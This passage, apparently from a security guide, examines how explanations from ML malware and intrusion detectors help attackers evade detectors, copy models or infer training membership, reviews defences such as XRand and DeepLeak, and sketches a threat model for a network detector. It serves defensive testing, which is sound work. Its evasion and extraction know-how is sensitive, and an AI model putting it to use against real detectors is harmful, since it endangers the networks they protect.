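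Explanations with too much detail can also lead to bad decisions, even if all of it is correct. Rastogi and colleagues cite earlier findings that security operations centres receive an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62%. Their interviewees said that long explanations slowed them down, and some said they might ignore an overly complicated one. They also report that adapting explanations to the analyst's role cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, but this is weak evidence because they do not state how many people took part in that test.

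A sound explanation can also mislead because it describes the detector's reasoning, not what actually happened. An accurate explanation of why Nadeem and colleagues' detector missed the remote-desktop flow would point to the port, which might reassure an analyst. In Rajhans's experiment, participants still made the wrong decision on 18% of alerts with the most successful type of explanation, although the study does not show how many of those errors the explanations caused.

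*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a system for deciding which suspicious files to examine first. The paper presents the system's explanations as a guide to inspection, not as evidence in themselves, and lists manipulation of explanations as a limitation that its tests did not cover.

Neither the survey nor the experiment shows that a false explanation changes an analyst's decision. To test this, researchers would have to give analysts the same alerts with genuine explanations, falsified explanations or no explanation, and compare their decisions. Until then, threat modellers can treat falsified explanations as a demonstrated risk where an attacker has access to the model or its reference data, but should mark the effect on analysts as plausible and untested.

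## Measuring how much risk an explanation adds

To measure how much risk an explanation adds, a tester needs to know how often the same attacker succeeds with and without it, and whether the attacker could produce a substitute. An attacker who evades a detector 78% of the time using its explanations might have done almost as well without them, so that success rate alone is not enough to rate the explanations as a high risk in a threat model.

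### Marginal leakage

Oksuz and colleagues compare an attack that uses an explanation with the same attack without it. The difference is the explanation's marginal leakage:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

- M is a measure of success, such as the share of malware files that get past the detector. If M measures the attacker's error, the sign is reversed.
- A is the attack.
- o is the detector's ordinary output, either a label or a score.
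- e is the explanation.
- K is the attacker's other knowledge and data.
- Q is the number of queries the attacker may make.

The two halves of the formula differ only in e. The tester can also fix the success level and compare the number of queries each version needs. In the MEGEX attack on an image model, gradients raised the copy's accuracy from 81.1% to 91.6% at a fixed 20 million queries. For a service that limits queries, that gain is less informative than the eightfold reduction in queries described earlier.

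Keeping the attack A fixed while removing the explanation is difficult, because an attack designed around an explanation cannot run without one. A tester can instead give the attack a placebo, such as the same SHAP values shuffled among the features. If the attack works equally well with the shuffled values, the real ones contributed nothing.

Comparing two attacks does not isolate the effect of the explanation if the attacks also differ in other ways. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) reports that an attack based on SHAP fooled an image classifier 73% of the time, against 52% for a standard gradient attack. But the gradient attack changes every pixel by the same amount, while the SHAP attack makes larger changes to the pixels that matter most. The 21-point gap may come from the SHAP values, the uneven changes, or both.

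### The three-way test

Marginal leakage measures how much an explanation helps an attacker who would otherwise have none. It does not measure how much the defender would gain by withholding it, because the attacker may be able to derive an explanation from a surrogate model. Testing this requires a third version of the attack, in which the attacker uses such a derived explanation.

In an invented example based on the ransomware author who uploads files to a public scanner, a tester tries to get the same 200 malware files past the detector in each version, with the same limits on queries and file changes.

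| Explanation available to the attacker | Files that evade the detector |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Derived from the attacker's own surrogate | 70% |
| Released by the scanner | 78% |

Released explanations raise the attacker's success rate by 38 percentage points, from 40% to 78%. If the company stopped releasing them, the attacker would train a surrogate model, derive explanations from it, and still succeed 70% of the time. Withholding the explanations therefore lowers the success rate by only 8 points. The threat model should base its rating for released explanations on those 8 points, and list the attacker's ability to derive explanations, which accounts for the other 30, as a separate threat.

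An attacker who is denied the released explanation will use whichever alternative works better, so

effect of withholding = success with the released explanation − the higher of the other two success rates

The result depends on the query budget. If the surrogate needs 5,000 queries and the scanner accepts 100 files a day, training the surrogate would take 50 days. An attacker with only a week might build a poor surrogate and evade the detector 45% of the time, and withholding the explanations would then lower the evasion rate by 33 percentage points. It is worth running the test with at least two budgets, one for a patient attacker and one for an attacker in a hurry.

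If the three figures were instead 75%, 77% and 78%, the detector would be easy to evade with or without explanations. Evasion should then get a high risk rating and the explanations a low one.

An 8-point gap can easily arise by chance. If the tester had used a different set of 200 files for each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 70% and 78% would be about 8.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. Using the same files for both versions narrows the margin. If 20 files evaded the detector only with the released explanation and 4 only with the derived one, the margin would be about 4.7 points.

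The released version must also match the way an attacker would obtain explanations. In the test, an intruder who has stolen one ticket should get only one explanation. If a service releases several kinds of explanation, the tester should remove them together as well as one at a time. A SHAP table and a counterfactual may reveal much the same information, so removing only one could make no difference.

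### When a better attack looks like a leak

A membership-inference experiment on images shows how easily a new attack method can be mistaken for an effect of explanations. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues started from the idea that a model's confidence in a training image falls faster when the parts the model relies on are altered. Their attacker uses an explanation to rank the pixels, alters more and more of them in that order, and records how the model's confidence changes. A second model, trained on the attacker's own surrogate, learns to recognise the pattern typical of training images.

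The attack uses explanations from Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from a neural network's internal layers. The measure of success is the share of training images the attack identified while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. A second version without explanations grouped pixels into segments by colour and texture and altered those instead. The table compares both versions with an older attack that uses only the model's output.

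| Image dataset | Older attack, no explanation | New attack, no explanation | New attack, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the new attack with explanations was ten times as successful as the older one. But it achieved about three-quarters of the improvement (3.4 of 4.5 points) without using explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest that this part came from querying the model several times per image. The results on road signs were similar, while on CINIC-10 the whole improvement depended on the explanations. Testing on only one of these datasets could therefore give a misleading picture of how much explanations matter.

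The version without explanations alters segments instead of single pixels, so the comparison is imperfect. In a closer comparison on CIFAR-100, the attack altered pixels in random order and identified 3.4% of the training images, compared with 5.0% with Grad-CAM. Two technical details mattered slightly more than the explanation. Success fell to 3.1% with a cruder way of filling in the altered pixels, and to 2.9% when the attack used a random selection of its confidence measurements instead of the most informative ones.

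Liu and colleagues also tried explanations from the attacker's surrogate, which completes the three-way test for CIFAR-100. With Grad-CAM, the attack's success was 5.0% with the real explanations, 3.9% with none and 2.8% with the surrogate's. An attacker denied the real explanations would therefore do better to use none, so withholding the real ones would reduce the attack's success from 5.0% to 3.9%.

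Later papers tend to attribute more of the attack's success to explanations. *DeepLeak* (2026) says the attack produced the highest membership leakage from explanations, and *TIER* (2026) treats changes guided by explanations as the main source of the leak. That account fits the CINIC-10 results better than the CIFAR-100 results. Oksuz and colleagues warn that the new procedure accounts for part of the success, but the range they quote for the attack, 2.2% to 3.7%, comes from the surrogate experiment. With the target's own explanations, the range across seven explanation methods was 4.3% to 5.2%.

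A test can also underestimate the risk an explanation adds. When Liu and colleagues added the heat maps to the inputs of an older type of attack, the attack identified between 0.3% and 0.6% of the CIFAR-100 training images, compared with 0.5% without them. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the explanations leaked nothing. A result of zero applies only to the way the attack used the explanation.

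The attacker's other resources matter too. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues combined their method with an attack that trains many imitation models. Their additions raised the attack's success from 1.1% to 2.6% with 16 imitation models, and from 7.2% to 8.3% with 256. An attacker with 256 models and no explanations therefore did far better than one with 16 models and explanations. These gains include the benefit of the new procedure, so they do not measure the effect of explanations alone.

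### Why random changes are a weak baseline

Many evasion studies compare an attacker who follows an explanation with one who changes features at random. Random changes don't represent a real attacker well because many of them make the input look more suspicious. In Amich and Eshete's experiment, more than a third of the unguided changes did this. Part of the gain from explanations may therefore come from avoiding obvious mistakes, which an attacker could often do without an explanation.

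One way is to make the malicious input more like an average benign one. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors, uses an attack of this kind:

x′ = x + ε(μ − x)

Here x contains the features of the malicious flow that the attacker may change, μ is the average of those features over benign flows, and ε sets how far to move x toward μ, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way to μ). If the average benign upload is 60 megabytes, an attacker who starts at 900 and sets ε to 0.5 arrives at 480. The attacker needs some idea of what normal traffic looks like but doesn't need an explanation. Similarly, someone attacking a malware detector could add only function calls that are common in benign programs.

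The right baseline depends on what the attacker can see. If the attacker can see the model's verdicts, the baseline could be trying changes and keeping those that help. Otherwise, the tester could ask an experienced analyst to list the features worth changing before anyone looks at an explanation.

The 94% and 54% evasion rates in Mangiacapre and colleagues' flow experiment compare guided changes with random ones, so they do not show how much SHAP would have helped an attacker who already knew what normal traffic looked like. Random changes are still useful as a control for checking whether an attack uses the explanation at all. An explanation should receive a high risk rating only if an attack that uses it beats the best attack the same person could carry out without it.

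### Choices that decide whether a result is usable

In membership inference, average figures can hide the cases that matter most. If an attack identifies 1% of records with certainty and guesses the rest, its accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than chance, yet it has exposed the people or companies behind that 1%. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of training records identified at a false-positive rate of 1% and, if there are enough records, 0.1%. With only 1,000 records from outside the training data, a rate of 0.1% allows a single false positive, so the result may depend on one unusual record.

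In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the risk that explanations added depended on the measure used. Adding heat maps to the older attack raised its AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.718 to as much as 0.843, but hardly changed its success at the low false-positive rate. For the new attack, adding Grad-CAM hardly changed the AUC (from 0.935 to 0.938), but raised success at the low false-positive rate from 3.9% to 5.0%.

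A study should also report how the attacker chose the records. Ma and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, selected records that seemed especially vulnerable. This made the attack precise but limited it to a small part of the data. Such a result can show that some records are at risk, but it does not measure the risk to a typical record.

In evasion tests, the tester needs to report the detector's false alarms. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* points out that a model that labels everything as an attack would seem perfectly robust. Such a model would be useless, but the marginal leakage of its explanations would be zero because nothing could evade it. All versions of the test should use the alarm threshold that the team uses in practice.

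Query counts are easy to misread because one request for a LIME or SHAP explanation can make the service run its model thousands of times, whereas an attacker who runs LIME from outside has to send those queries themselves. Oksuz and colleagues recommend counting outside requests and, where possible, the internal runs they cause. The size and precision of each reply also matter, since a full list of 500 attributions to six decimal places contains far more information than the names of the top five features.

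The test must let the attacker adapt. If a service adds random noise to its explanations, an attacker can request the same explanation repeatedly and average the replies. If the noise is independent, averaging 100 replies reduces the typical error to a tenth. He and colleagues describe a similar problem in malware detection, where many leading defences were built on the assumption that function-call features were robust, but recent attacks broke those features. A fixed attack can also make a weak model look strong. Rajhans and Khawarey, for example, obtained a near-perfect robustness score from an attack unsuited to decision trees.

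Requiring changes to work in problem space can alter the gap between guided and unguided attackers, as well as their success rates. If an explanation ranks first a feature that no attacker can change without breaking the program, the guided attacker can have a large advantage in feature space that disappears when the tester counts only working malware. *A Three-Axis Stress Test* keeps its altered flows within plausible limits but acknowledges that an attacker still might not be able to produce them. Sánchez Collado argues that tests on power grids need real protocols and physical limits for the same reason. Every version of the attack should face the same constraints, and the tester should run each altered file or send the altered traffic before counting it as a success.

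The test data should also be newer than the training data. A detector trained on files from January to June should be tested on malware from July onwards, because a random split can put near-identical members of one malware family in both sets. Of the 16 representative malware detectors that He and colleagues list, only one used a dataset selected with time in mind. An explanation stolen from a March ticket may be of little help to an attacker after the team retrains the detector in April, so a tester could repeat the attack with explanations of different ages.

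Tests of membership inference, by contrast, should draw training and non-training records from the same period. If the training records are all older, an attack may appear to detect training data when it only detects older files.

### How often published attacks can be repeated

A team that cannot run its own test has to rely on published figures, and few of these are easy to check. Sánchez Collado tried to reproduce the results of the 34 smart-grid studies surveyed in the dissertation, all from before 2024. Only six (18%) provided source code. An earlier review of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences found code for 39%.

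Four of the six packages included code for the attack itself. Only one set of code ran without repairs. Some packages lacked data files or program modules, and others did not state which library versions they needed. After Sánchez Collado modified another set of code to run with newer libraries, the results changed slightly, even with the same random seed.

Only one of the 34 studies used explanations, and it was also the only one whose claims the review found to be consistent. That study was Sánchez Collado's own co-written paper, so the review contains no independent confirmation of an explanation-guided attack on a smart grid.

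Most of these studies did not involve explanations, and their results may be correct even though the code is missing. But if researchers cannot rerun an attack, they cannot measure how its results change when the explanation is removed. Anyone citing such an attack in a threat model should record its success rate as the result of the whole attack and the explanation's contribution as unknown.

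## Choosing controls and keeping explanations useful

A control on explanations is worth using only if it blocks a path that an attacker could take. Limiting queries, for example, doesn't protect explanations in a stolen ticket, and a public scanner that explains every verdict remains a risk even if old tickets are encrypted. Oksuz and colleagues compared published defences with the five acquisition paths and concluded that no single mechanism covers them all. The table matches seven controls to the paths they block and the assets they protect.

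| Control | Path it closes or narrows | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by role | Privileged access; release by the target | The model and the records being explained | Stolen accounts and dishonest authorised readers |
| Less detail | Release by the target; someone else's report | The model and the records being explained | Explanations that attackers derive themselves |
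| Query limits | Release by the target; derivation by the attacker | Mainly the model | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts |
| Noise | Release by the target | Only the asset that the tests covered | Derived explanations, and averaging of repeated replies |
| Differentially private training | None, but explanations reveal less about training records | Training records | The model and the records being explained |
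| Storage and retention rules | Someone else's report | The records being explained | Copies that readers have legitimately shared |
| Review before publishing | Published global artifact | The model and the training records | Everything, once outsiders have a copy |

### Giving each reader less

The simplest controls need no new algorithm. In interviews by Rastogi and colleagues, analysts sorting new alerts rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores. A first ticket could therefore read "unusually large upload at an unusual hour", and only designers and senior investigators would see the full SHAP table.

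Rounding contributions also reveals less to an attacker. In the linear detector described earlier, a contribution of +0.42 let an attacker calculate the size of a 900-megabyte upload to within 10 megabytes. If it were rounded to +0.4, the attacker could only place the upload between 760 and 960 megabytes. Counterfactuals must be rounded more carefully. That detector passes night-time uploads below 400 megabytes, so rounding a counterfactual of 380 up to 400 would produce an example that still triggers the alarm. A service can also return one counterfactual instead of several, since a varied set makes a model easier to copy.

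Query limits slow an attacker who has to probe a service thousands of times. But as Oksuz and colleagues note, an attack using counterfactuals may need so few queries that it looks like ordinary use, and an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. A limit per verified customer is harder to get around than a limit per account.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures for stored reports: accounts with only the permissions they need, encryption, retention limits and audit logs. Teams need not keep an explanation as long as the alert. After an incident closes, they may need the verdict and the analyst's finding for retraining, but not the SHAP values. Teams also need to test rules or simplified models for leaks before publishing them.

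### XRand and the choice of a backdoor trigger

Where a service has to release detailed explanations, researchers have tried altering them. *XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) defends a cloud malware scanner against the explanation-guided backdoor of Severi and colleagues. It changes which features seem to point most strongly towards "benign", so that the attacker builds the trigger from the wrong ones.

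It works in two steps. First, the defender ranks the features over the scanner's own training data. Each of the top k features then either keeps its place or swaps with one of the next τ features in the ranking. It keeps its place with probability

p = e^β ÷ (e^β + τ − 1)

where β sets how often features stay put. Swaps that would distort the explanations least are the most likely. In the second step, the defender adjusts the SHAP values for each uploaded file as little as possible, so that they follow the new order.

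A privacy budget, ε, limits β by capping how much the released ranking can reveal about the original. A smaller ε means more swapping. Nguyen and colleagues set τ to 50, so if the defender divides a budget of ε = 1 equally among ten features, each keeps its place at most about 2% of the time. The defender draws the swaps only once, so averaging repeated replies doesn't remove them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the XRand defence on two classifiers trained on the EMBER malware data. With 1% of the training data poisoned, 77.8% of the malware carrying the trigger evaded LightGBM, a model made of decision trees. XRand at ε = 1 reduced this to 10.2%. At ε = 10, it reduced the rate for a neural network to 5.3%.

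These figures apply to an attacker who relies on the released explanations. The comparison does not include attackers who generate explanations from a surrogate model instead, so the real protection may be weaker. Oksuz and colleagues add that nobody has validated this protection against extraction, membership inference or reconstruction.

The explanations seem to stay useful, although the test was lenient. Nguyen and colleagues removed the 20% of features that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the detector's score moved. Original and altered explanations did about equally well. But 20% of 2,351 features is about 470, so the result may hardly change when ten features near the top change places. An analyst who reads only the top five would be more likely to notice. XRand alters the features that point towards "benign", so it mainly damages explanations of benign verdicts.

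### Clipping, masking and noise

*DeepLeak* addresses a different leak, membership inference, and covers 15 explanation methods. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, it searches for settings that leak less while keeping the explanations stable. For methods without them, such as plain gradients, it clips extreme scores to a fixed range, sets weak scores to zero (masking), and adds random noise.

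SHAP values from the accounts-office upload show what these steps do to an explanation, with invented limits and noise:

| Feature | Original | Clipped at ±0.30 | Scores under 0.10 masked | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload size | +0.48 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| Time | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.28 |
| Destination port | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.02 |

Both the attacker and the analyst now get less information. The hour ranks above the upload size, and the contributions plus the base value of 0.10 add up to 0.67 instead of the detector's score of 0.76.

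Across the methods tested, hardening cut membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. The small utility loss is weak evidence that the explanations stayed useful, because *DeepLeak* measures utility by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A blank explanation would score perfectly because it never changes. Clipping and masking alone lowered measured utility, and adding noise brought it back up, though an analyst would probably not find an explanation more useful with noise added.

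The leakage figure also has limits. The tests used only images, and the method searches for settings that defeat one attack, with no formal guarantee against others. In that attack, the adversary has part of the real training data and practises with non-member images drawn from a different distribution. When member and non-member images came from the same distribution, the attack found at most 0.52% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Some of the leakage that *DeepLeak* removes may therefore reflect differences between datasets rather than membership. A security team could borrow the three steps, but it would have to measure both leakage and usefulness again on its own detector.

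Visibly changing an explanation may do nothing to protect the model. Yan and colleagues copied image models using their predictions and Grad-CAM or LIME explanations, then tested a simple perturbation of the explanations as a defence. Oksuz and colleagues report that this changed the stolen copy's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on one dataset and 0.65 on the other, so the altered explanations evidently still contained what the attacker needed.

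### MemGuard and the unprotected channel

A defence can also protect the wrong output. MemGuard adds calculated noise to a model's confidence scores to make an attacker's membership classifier less accurate, without changing any verdict. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) criticised MemGuard's original tests for not considering attackers who adapt to the defence.

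Explanations gave attackers another way around MemGuard, which altered the predictions but left the feature scores unchanged. Liu and colleagues ran their membership attack against a model it protected, using LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack still reached an AUC between 0.872 and 0.885.

Conversely, an attacker may need only the predictions when a service adds noise to its explanations. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the outputs together. For a scanner that returns a score, a SHAP table and a counterfactual, this means finding the best attack that uses any combination of the three.

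### What private training protects

At each step of differentially private training, the algorithm computes the change that each record would make to the model, caps its size and adds random noise. Leaving aside a small allowance for failure, the guarantee is

probability of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak, although the noise may still hinder attacks in practice.

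The guarantee extends to explanations computed from the finished model alone, because further calculation can't recover what training left out. But SHAP also needs reference data, and if a team uses real flows for this, private training doesn't cover that use. Patel and colleagues developed a separate method to protect the data used to build an explanation.

Private training doesn't protect the record being explained, because that record reaches the model only after training has finished. Suppose the noise added in private training changes the linear detector's weight for upload size from 0.0005 to 0.00048, and the reference mean is still 60 megabytes. An upload of 900 megabytes now gets a contribution of 0.00048 × 840 = 0.4032. The attacker measures the new weight with two queries, as before, and calculates the upload's size as 0.4032 ÷ 0.00048 + 60 = 900 megabytes. Protecting the upload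 requires coarser explanations or tighter control of the report. Private training doesn't keep the model itself secret either.

It can also make a detector worse. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained their two models with several privacy budgets:

| Model | Without private training | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainwave recordings | 96% accurate | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| Wi-Fi signals | 100% accurate | 40% | 75% | 86% |

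They found that releasing counterfactuals weakened the protection. On the brainwave data, the accuracy of the membership attack rose from 26% to 43% at ε = 1 and from 27% to 79% at ε = 3, but its precision stayed between 67% and 69%. This could happen if about two-thirds of the tested records came from the training data and the attack labelled more of them as members. The result is weak evidence that counterfactuals defeat private training, but it is a reason to test private training with explanations switched on.

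A team can instead add the privacy protection to the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues review earlier work in which Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into the counterfactual generator. The resulting counterfactuals did little to improve model extraction and kept some of their usefulness. This defence protects the model, so the training records would still need separate protection.

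### Using explanations to catch attacks

Withholding explanations from everyone would also deprive defenders of them. Nadeem and colleagues used a SHAP plot to discover that their botnet detector relied on start times, a weakness that a team without such plots might leave in place. Sánchez Collado points out that in the MMS detector that converts packets into images, each pixel corresponds to one byte. An analyst can therefore trace a highlighted region to the exact packet field behind an alert, and perhaps write a simple rule to block such packets.

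Explanations may also reveal tampering with an input. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, assumed that an altered network flow gets an unusual pattern of SHAP values even when its features look ordinary. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on the SHAP values of unaltered flows. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new flow's SHAP values poorly, the system flags the flow as altered.

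The test used traffic from a network of 105 connected devices. The comparison model was an autoencoder that its makers had trained on altered examples:

| Errors per 10,000 flows | SHAP-based detector | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered flows flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM attacks missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD attacks missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool attacks missed | 96 | 3,351 |

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool use the classifier's gradients to alter an input. The attacker in these tests targeted only the intrusion detector and did not try to keep the SHAP pattern normal. An attacker who knew about the second detector could try to fool both, so the low error rates don't show how well the detectors would perform against an adaptive attacker.

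The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Sharma and colleagues describe training the autoencoder only on explanations of malicious flows. If the unaltered test flows were also malicious, the 45 false alarms are weak evidence about benign traffic. Even if the rate carried over, the detector would raise 4,500 false alarms a day on a network with a million daily flows. The published SHAP values are also identical for FGSM and DeepFool on all 39 features, which is implausible for two different attacks and suggests an error.

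*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* is more cautious, recommending changes in SHAP values as a secondary signal of altered traffic. It covers two neural networks that process sequences of flows, each about 96% accurate on unaltered traffic. FGSM lowered their accuracy to 61% and 51%. Changes in the SHAP values helped to identify altered traffic, but in larger tests they did not separate it cleanly from the rest.

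A team can use explanations in this way without showing them to anyone. The monitoring program computes the SHAP values, compares them with the usual pattern and then discards them, so the defence adds little to what an outsider can obtain. It does require extra computation for each flow.

### A moving target for the attacker

Sánchez Collado also tried to make leaked explanations less useful by changing the system they describe. The experiment used Modbus detectors that, like those in the evasion tests described earlier, relied heavily on the device address. A moving-target defence changes this address at random with each connection, so a detector cannot depend on it as much.

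| Detector | Accuracy with fixed addresses | Accuracy with changing addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 99% | 95% |
| Isolation forest | 87% | 47% |
| One-class SVM | 48% | 26% |

The last two detectors learn without labels, and the defence made them perform much worse. The random forest still worked because it relied more on other features. The average SHAP value of the payload length rose from 0.002 to 0.014. The address still ranked first, though its value fell from 0.021 to 0.019, so an attacker who had read the old explanations would still have known the most important feature.

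Deliberate evasion remained easy. When an attacker altered the traffic with a gradient-based method, the random forest's accuracy fell to 13% and the linear SVM's to 0%. The detailed results support only the conclusion that the random forest tolerates random changes of address, although according to the dissertation's summary, the defence significantly improves robustness and keeps accuracy at about 95% under adversarial changes. A real installation would also need a gateway to translate the changing addresses, which adds delay and another point of failure.

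Sánchez Collado recommends detecting some attacks without machine learning. For example, intruders often intercept local traffic by claiming another device's IP address. A program can raise an alarm whenever the same IP address appears with two hardware addresses, and knowing this rule does not help the intruder avoid detection.

### What EU law allows a company to withhold

A company can't always choose the most secretive option. In the European Union, its duties depend on who is asking:

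| Who asks | Main legal basis | What they can expect |
|---|---|---|
| The operator of a high-risk AI system | AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions, and the information needed to interpret the output |
| An authority checking compliance | The supervisory powers in the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Documentation and further access, under duties of confidentiality |
| A person affected by a decision | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 | An understandable account of the decision about them |

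None of these provisions requires a company to publish SHAP values or to explain verdicts to anyone who uploads a file. Private auditors and system integrators usually get access through a contract, which the company can use to limit what they see, copy and keep.

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the strongest claim. Under Article 15, they can ask for a copy of their personal data, which may include a stored explanation of an alert about their laptop. If a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An alert that an analyst investigates properly would not normally qualify, but an automatic decision to suspend an employee might. A score that people follow almost without question might also qualify, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case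 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

The Court explained what "meaningful information" involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

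The company could not refuse outright by citing trade secrets. If it believes the information contains them, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The judgment did not deal with a company that fears the information would help intruders. Article 15 protects the rights of others when people request copies, and national laws may restrict access for purposes such as preventing crime. A company would therefore need to rely on a specific legal ground rather than a general appeal to security.

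The AI Act imposes further duties, mostly for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for operators to interpret the output. Article 15 requires protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A provider must therefore guard against leaks while still giving operators the information they need to use the system. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions and the AI system's role in them.

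Most intrusion detectors probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act classes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of energy and water supply as high-risk, but recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding. Sánchez Collado expects regulation to make explanations mandatory in critical infrastructure, an argument that is stronger for a system that helps run the grid than for one that only monitors its network traffic. Article 86 also excludes the critical-infrastructure category, even for high-risk systems.

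A tool's intended purpose can affect whether the Act treats it as high-risk. The Act lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour as high-risk, so a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats needs a separate legal assessment, even if its maker sells it as a security product.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on the high-risk uses it lists. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the core requirements for these systems, including Articles 13 and 15, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A team should take the date from the current consolidated text, not from a summary written before the amendments. The GDPR's access rights do not depend on this timetable.

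An explanation for an affected person can usually be much less risky than an open interface. If the accounts office automatically suspended an employee after the night-time upload, it could tell the employee that the upload's size and timing led to the decision, and that a much smaller transfer would not have led to suspension. It would give this explanation once, after checking the employee's identity, and would not explain how it would treat other hypothetical uploads.

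## A complete threat model for a network intrusion detector

Suppose a security company (the provider) monitors network traffic for 40 client organisations, including a hospital, several law firms and a factory. It uses a single detector to classify the traffic of all 40. Its 15 analysts investigate the alerts, and the provider retrains the detector every week on their findings. The company and its figures are invented, but the studies cited as evidence are real.

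### Scope and assets

The threat model covers everything from the sensor in a client's network to the monthly report the client receives. It leaves out the provider's email, payroll and training servers, which can go into an ordinary STRIDE analysis.

The detector is an ensemble of boosted decision trees. It reads 60 features, such as the number of bytes sent and the number of outside addresses contacted. The feature extractor calculates the features for each device and destination port over 30 seconds.

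Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, name eight types of AI asset. They list explanations separately from other outputs because attacks often need specific details about an output. Their list fits this service as follows:

| Type of asset | In this service |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Flow records from 40 networks |
| Outputs | Verdicts |
| Output details or explanations | Feature names for clients' software, SHAP values for analysts and monthly reports |
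| Datasets | 2 million labelled training records, and 500 reference records for SHAP |
| Model parameters | The trees and their thresholds |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The detection rates that a new model must reach |
| Validation or monitoring results | Reviews of missed attacks and false alarms |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the 30-second window |

The provider adds the clients' networks, which the detector exists to protect, and the analysts' time.

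### Data flow and trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties who do not fully trust each other. In this service, data crosses one at steps 1, 3, 4 and 6:

1. A sensor in the client's network sends flow records to the provider. Anyone who controls a device on that network can shape some of the records.
2. The provider's servers extract the features and classify each record.
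3. The client's software receives the verdict. If the verdict is "malicious", it also receives the names of the three features with the highest SHAP values. Many clients copy these answers into their own logs.
4. An analyst sees the top five features for each alert, with their values and SHAP contributions. The client can add a comment, such as "this was our backup".
5. The analyst's finding becomes a label. Each week, the provider adds 4,000 findings to the training data, along with 36,000 records that raised no alert, which it labels benign without review. It removes the oldest 40,000 records, so each record stays for 50 weeks.
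6. A program writes a monthly report for each client, listing every alert with its date, a device number and the SHAP contributions of the top five features. It omits the feature values for privacy. The reports stay on a web portal indefinitely, and clients pass them on to insurers and auditors.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also distinguish several ways to read or change an asset. Someone who sends traffic past the sensor can "contribute" to the training data, meaning they can add to it but not read it. By adding data, they can influence the model and then its explanations.

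Explanations also influence labels in this service, because analysts read the explanations before they choose a label. If a misleading explanation causes one wrong label, that label stays in the training data for 50 retrainings.

### Four attackers

The provider describes each attacker with the six-part scheme from Oksuz and colleagues:

| | Malicious client | Outsider with a stolen report | Insider | Feedback poisoner |
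|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Evade or copy the detector | Learn about a client's network | Hide a client's alerts | Teach the detector to accept an attack |
| Knowledge of the model | Knows that it reads flow records | None | Full | Guesses from the product description |
| Prediction output | A verdict on each record | The alerts in the report | Verdicts and scores | Usually none |
| Explanations | Three feature names per alert | Five SHAP contributions per alert | All, through privileged access | None needed |
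| Other data | Its own traffic | Possibly another client's reports | All clients' records | Harmless traffic to imitate |
| Queries | As many as its network can generate | None | Unlimited | Traffic from one device, for weeks |

"Malicious client" includes a client that an intruder has compromised, because an intruder who takes over a client's log server gets the same access as a company that subscribes in order to attack the service. Such a subscription may seem unlikely, but if each of the 40 clients has a 5% chance of a break-in per year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

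### Threats at each stage

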